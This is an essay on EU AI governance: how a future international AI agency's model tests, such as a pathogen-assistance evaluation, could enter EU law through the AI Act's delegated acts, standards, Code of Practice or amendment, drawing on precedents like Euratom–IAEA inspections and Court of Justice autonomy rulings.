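The Council of Europe's AI convention took almost four years from the first drafting session to ratification, including 20 months after the EU signed it. Political resistance does not explain the delay, since the Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Szczepanski's *Council of Europe AI Convention* (2026) reports that the Parliament's committees had found the text compatible with the AI Act.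 An agency with inspectors and a budget would be much more controversial than the convention.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, the EU's.

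No EU country appears on that list because the EU joined alone. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) explains that the EU has exclusive competence because the convention overlaps to a large extent with the AI Act. National security caused no difficulty because the convention excludes it, and the decision instructs the Commission not to discuss AI for national security at meetings of the convention's parties.

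The EU will ask for 27 votes at meetings of the parties, one for each member state. If the other parties refuse, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the EU. Each member state may also send a representative with the Commission's delegation.

An AI agency would raise the same problem more acutely. The IAEA's Board has 35 seats, and a board of that size would not give the EU 27 votes. Large member states might prefer their own seats to a single seat held by the Commission. The Council left this possible by adding that the division of powers needs to be assessed afresh for each future AI treaty. The convention is therefore a good precedent for the procedure but a weaker one for who would hold seats.

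### Following one new test into EU law

If the EU joined an agency, the agency might introduce a new test. Before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a developer would have to check whether the model would help an untrained person make a pathogen.

The AI Office might be able to use this test without any new law. Article 55 already requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The AI Office could argue that a test many governments have agreed on reflects the state of the art. But a developer could reply that its own test is just as good, and a court might agree. The EU would therefore need a clearer rule if it wanted every developer to use the same test.

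A delegated act seems the obvious way to bring an agency's decision into EU law. After consulting national experts, the Commission adopts the act under a power in the original law, to supplement or amend that law's non-essential parts. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament, currently 361 of 720, or a qualified majority in the Council. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power.

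The European Commission cannot use this power to change the duty to test. That duty is in Article 55, which is not among the provisions that Article 97 allows delegated acts to change. The Commission can alter the compute threshold and add benchmarks for deciding which models count as systemic risks, but Article 51 requires it to be responding to technological developments, so an agency's vote alone would not be a sufficient reason.

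The Commission can also change what companies have to document, as the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* explains. It could probably require developers to report their results on the agency's test. A developer that had not taken the test might write that it had no result. That would be embarrassing but not obviously illegal, and the AI Office would then know which developers to question.

A harmonised standard could describe the test itself in detail. The European standards bodies write one at the Commission's request, and they can build on an international text. If the Commission then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the AI Office must assume that a developer that follows the standard meets the duties it covers, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* calls a presumption of conformity. Developers may still use another method if they can show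 that it works.

Standards are slow to write because many companies and national bodies have to agree on them. The Commission requested the first AI Act standards, for high-risk systems, in May 2023 and wanted them within about two years. In 2024 its Joint Research Centre found that the work was going more slowly than expected and that the committees often struggled to reach consensus. These delays were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026.

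If the standards bodies refuse a request or miss the deadline, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 41*, developers of general-purpose models must then follow these specifications or justify a solution that is at least equivalent. A committee of national officials votes on the draft, and a qualified majority against it would normally block it. Common specifications come close to a compulsory test, but the Commission can write them only after requesting a standard and failing to get a suitable one.

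The Code of Practice would be quicker to change. According to *Article 56* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office should take international approaches into account when it encourages such codes. This is the clearest opening for an agency's work in the rules on frontier models. Independent experts began drafting the current code in September 2024, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and published it in July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. Adding one test to it should take less time.

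But a company can decline to sign the Code or accept only part of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the European Commission, a company that opts out of a chapter loses that chapter's help in proving compliance.

The Commission can give the Code "general validity" across the EU, though the Act does not specify what this would mean for companies that never signed. It can also replace an inadequate code with common rules. Since the Omnibus, the Commission itself has assessed whether a code is adequate, after taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission could perhaps argue that a code without the new pathogen test had become inadequate. A company would probably challenge that in court, because the Commission accepted the Code in August 2025.

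Amending the AI Act is the most reliable route but could be the slowest. The Act took a little over 39 months, from April 2021 to August 2024, and the Omnibus that amended it took just over eight. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) voted on its amendments on 26 March, negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Parliament approved the final text on 16 June. The law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

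The Omnibus passed quickly partly because the high-risk rules were about to apply on 2 August, which gave everyone involved the same deadline, and partly because it mostly gave companies more time. A new duty for a few powerful developers would meet more resistance, above all from the US government. But legislators also added the ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent in the same eight months, so they can impose new obligations quickly when they agree on them.

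| Route | Who decides | Who can block it | Likely time | Would every developer have to take the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Commission | Parliament or Council | Three to six months, plus drafting | No, but developers might have to report the result |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The standards bodies, or the Commission by not publishing the reference | Two years or more | No, if another method works as well |
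| Code of Practice | Expert drafters and the AI Office, with assessment by the Commission | Nobody outright, but companies can refuse to sign | Several months | Signatories only |
| Amendment of the AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Any of the three institutions | 8 to 39 months | Yes |

The EU could amend Article 55 of the Act once to let the Commission add internationally agreed tests by delegated act. If the agency issued a new test every year, the EU could hardly amend the Act each time. EU law on long-lasting toxic chemicals already works this way. When the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a UN treaty, agree to ban a substance, the Commission can add it to the EU's list by delegated act, and the Parliament and the Council can still object.

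EU law can refer directly to an outside body's rules. EU wine legislation used recommendations of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, which the EU had never joined. Germany challenged the Council's practice of setting a common EU position on those recommendations, but in 2014 the Court of Justice held that the Council could do so because the recommendations had a decisive influence on EU law.

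Adopting the agency's decisions automatically would be fast and would prevent anyone from weakening a test before it entered EU law. It would also give foreign governments, including rivals, a say over European companies that the Parliament could not easily undo. A delegated act is a better compromise for AI, since a delay of three to six months is tolerable and elected politicians keep a veto. Legislators would probably still have to decide which test result keeps a model off the market, because delegated acts can cover only non-essential details.

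### What an outside body may not decide

The EU cannot let an agency decide what EU law means, whatever method it uses to adopt the agency's rules. The Court of Justice has held since the 1990s that no outside body may bind the EU's institutions to a particular interpretation of EU law. Lawyers call this principle the autonomy of EU law. One reason for it is that the same rules apply in 27 countries, and interpretations of them would soon diverge if two courts could each make final rulings.

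The Court of Justice applied this principle in 1991 when it rejected a planned common court for the European Economic Area, a market linking the European Communities, the EU's predecessor, with neighbours such as Norway and Sweden. The agreement creating the area repeated many Community rules word for word, so the new court's interpretation of it would also have influenced how Community law was interpreted. The neighbours then set up their own court. In 2014 the Court of Justice also blocked the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights on the terms then negotiated, partly to protect the autonomy of EU law.

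The Court of Justice was more accommodating in 2019, when it accepted the investment tribunals in the EU's trade agreement with Canada. The tribunals may interpret only the agreement and must treat EU law as fact. They can award damages but cannot annul an EU law, and they may not question the level of public protection the EU has chosen.

An AI agency could therefore find that a model had failed the pathogen test, because that is a finding under the agency's own rules. It could not rule that the developer had broken Article 55 or tell the Commission what counts as a "systemic risk". Even the Commission's guidelines on the Act are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. If negotiators copied the AI Act's definitions into a treaty to save time, they would risk repeating the mistake of 1991. The treaty should therefore use its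 own terms and state that the agency's findings do not settle questions of EU law.

Powers over individual companies would raise a further problem, as the case of Yassin Kadi illustrates. In 2001 the UN Security Council put Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of supporting terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as far as it concerned him because he had had no real chance to defend himself, even though the EU was carrying out a binding UN decision.

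If an AI agency ordered a model off the market and the Commission enforced the order, the developer could go to court in Luxembourg, and the Commission would have to produce evidence. That would be awkward if the case relied on another government's intelligence, or on a test that had to stay secret to remain useful. But court review would also help protect companies operating in the EU from an agency that abused its power.

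The principle concerns legal interpretation and does not prevent foreign inspectors from visiting a data centre in Frankfurt, counting the chips and publishing what they find. Critics can still fairly say that the EU's position makes it a difficult partner, since it would ask China to accept outside judgment while keeping final authority over its own law.

### How Euratom and the IAEA share inspections

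The EU already has an arrangement of this kind in nuclear energy. The Commission's Euratom inspectors had been carrying out inspections since around 1960. When Euratom's members without nuclear weapons prepared to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they had to accept IAEA inspections too. To avoid duplicate work, the members, Euratom and the IAEA signed a joint agreement in April 1973, which took effect in February 1977.

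Plant operators send their accounts to the Commission, which checks them and passes the information to the IAEA. Euratom inspects the plants under EU law. IAEA inspectors take part in or observe many of these visits and can make their own measurements. The IAEA must take account of how well Euratom's system works, but it reaches its own conclusion on whether any material is missing.

The two inspectorates still duplicated much of each other's work until 1992, when they agreed on a new partnership under which they share equipment and avoid sending two inspectors where one would do.

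When safeguards rules are broken, the IAEA deals with states, whereas the European Commission can act against a company. In 1990 the Commission placed a nuclear fuel plant in Lingen, Germany, under administration for four months because its operator had broken the rules.

An AI agency and the AI Office could divide their work similarly. Developers would send their documents to the AI Office, which would evaluate the models and impose any fines. The agency would receive the results, observe some evaluations and repeat a few. If the AI Office carried out 40 evaluations a year and got five badly wrong, an agency that repeated eight at random, a fifth of the total, would have about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of the five and so being able to discover the problem.

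The Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and some of them could come from the agency. Sharing the results with the agency is harder, because the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries but doesn't clearly let it do so with an international organisation. A treaty or a short amendment would have to allow this.

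One weakness of the nuclear arrangement as a model is that Euratom had carried out inspections for years before the IAEA arrived, whereas the AI Office has few staff and only recent powers. An international agency could not rely on the Office's results until the Office had a record to judge.

Other countries would also want the same treatment as the EU. The Soviet Union objected in the 1960s that Euratom's members would in effect be inspecting themselves, and Japan later insisted on terms as favourable as Euratom's before it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976. If the AI Office did most of the checking in Europe, the United States and China would surely ask for their own institutes to do the same at home. The agency would therefore need the right to repeat tests everywhere, and it would have to be willing to say when a powerful member's inspectors were not good enough.

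Neither nuclear inspectorate solves the problem of military use. Euratom's safeguards do not cover material intended for defence, including material for France's weapons programme.

### When the agency's rules and the AI Act differ

An agency with nearly 200 members would probably agree on weaker rules than the EU's, but this need not cause a conflict. The Commission describes the Council of Europe's convention as a common minimum standard that allows parties to protect people more strictly, and the agency's treaty could do the same. European developers would then meet the higher EU standard, and the agency would raise standards elsewhere.

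Problems would arise if members also promised to accept each other's tests. Shared testing is one of the main attractions of an agency for companies. But if the agency's pathogen test had 100 questions and the AI Office thought a reliable test needed 500, a mutual-recognition clause might require the EU to admit a model it considered poorly tested. The EU's treaties with other countries rank above its ordinary legislation, so the AI Act would not automatically prevail.

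Trade law could add to the pressure. World Trade Organization members must base technical regulations for goods on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002 Peru used this rule to successfully challenge an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, contrary to an international food standard. The rule would not apply to AI models that customers use over the internet if these count as services, which they may. But the US government could still cite a weak international standard and call the EU's stricter test a trade barrier.

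Stricter agency rules would create the opposite problem. If the agency required the pathogen test before a developer used a model internally, the EU would have a duty to the other members to introduce that rule. A company in Paris would not have to obey it until the EU changed its law. France could not easily add the rule through its own law, because the AI Act generally harmonises the rules in full and leaves member states little room to add requirements. Until it changed its law, the EU would be in breach of the treaty and might lose its certificate under a scheme like that of Trager and colleagues.

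The EU could reduce these risks by accepting an agency's rules only as a minimum, keeping the right to run extra tests, and asking for a fixed period, perhaps a year, to put stricter rules into law. Under the first two conditions, companies would lose some of the benefit of a single test, but that tradeoff seems worthwhile as long as nobody knows how good the agency's tests would be.

### Should one process wait for the other?

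The EU has reasonable grounds to wait for an international agreement before it changes its frontier rules again. Companies would adapt only once, and European negotiators could offer a future change in EU law in return for concessions. Reopening the Act is also risky. Legislators left the frontier rules alone in the Omnibus, but a proposal to add one test would give critics of those rules a chance to remove other provisions.

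The timetables are a strong reason not to wait. Suppose governments met Guterres's deadline and signed a treaty in November 2027. If the EU then took as long to ratify it as it did with the Council of Europe's convention, it would ratify in July 2029. If the agency adopted its first test that same month and the EU then had to amend the AI Act, the test would start to bind developers between March 2030 and October 2032. Applying the treaty provisionally could save much of the time before ratification, but not the time needed to amend the Act.

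Treaty talks and EU lawmaking can hinder each other even when nobody plans to wait. Talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention stalled in autumn 2022 because the Commission did not yet have a mandate to negotiate for the EU. Work on the convention and the AI Act then proceeded in parallel, and both adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, which spared the EU a later conflict.

The AI Act binds companies directly, whereas the convention lets each party choose whether to apply its obligations to private companies or to deal with them by "other appropriate measures". If the EU had waited for the convention and then copied it, Europe might have had no enforceable duties for frontier developers. The AI Act also gave the EU exclusive competence to negotiate as one party.

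The EU could sensibly prepare its law for international tests now and leave the tests themselves until later. The Commission must report on its delegated powers by about November 2028, nine months before their first five-year term ends. It could ask then, or earlier, for the power to update the tests under Article 55. The first tests could come from the AI Office and the network of national institutes. The Commission could adopt an international agency's tests in the same way if one were created, and the EU could keep its own tests up to date even without one.
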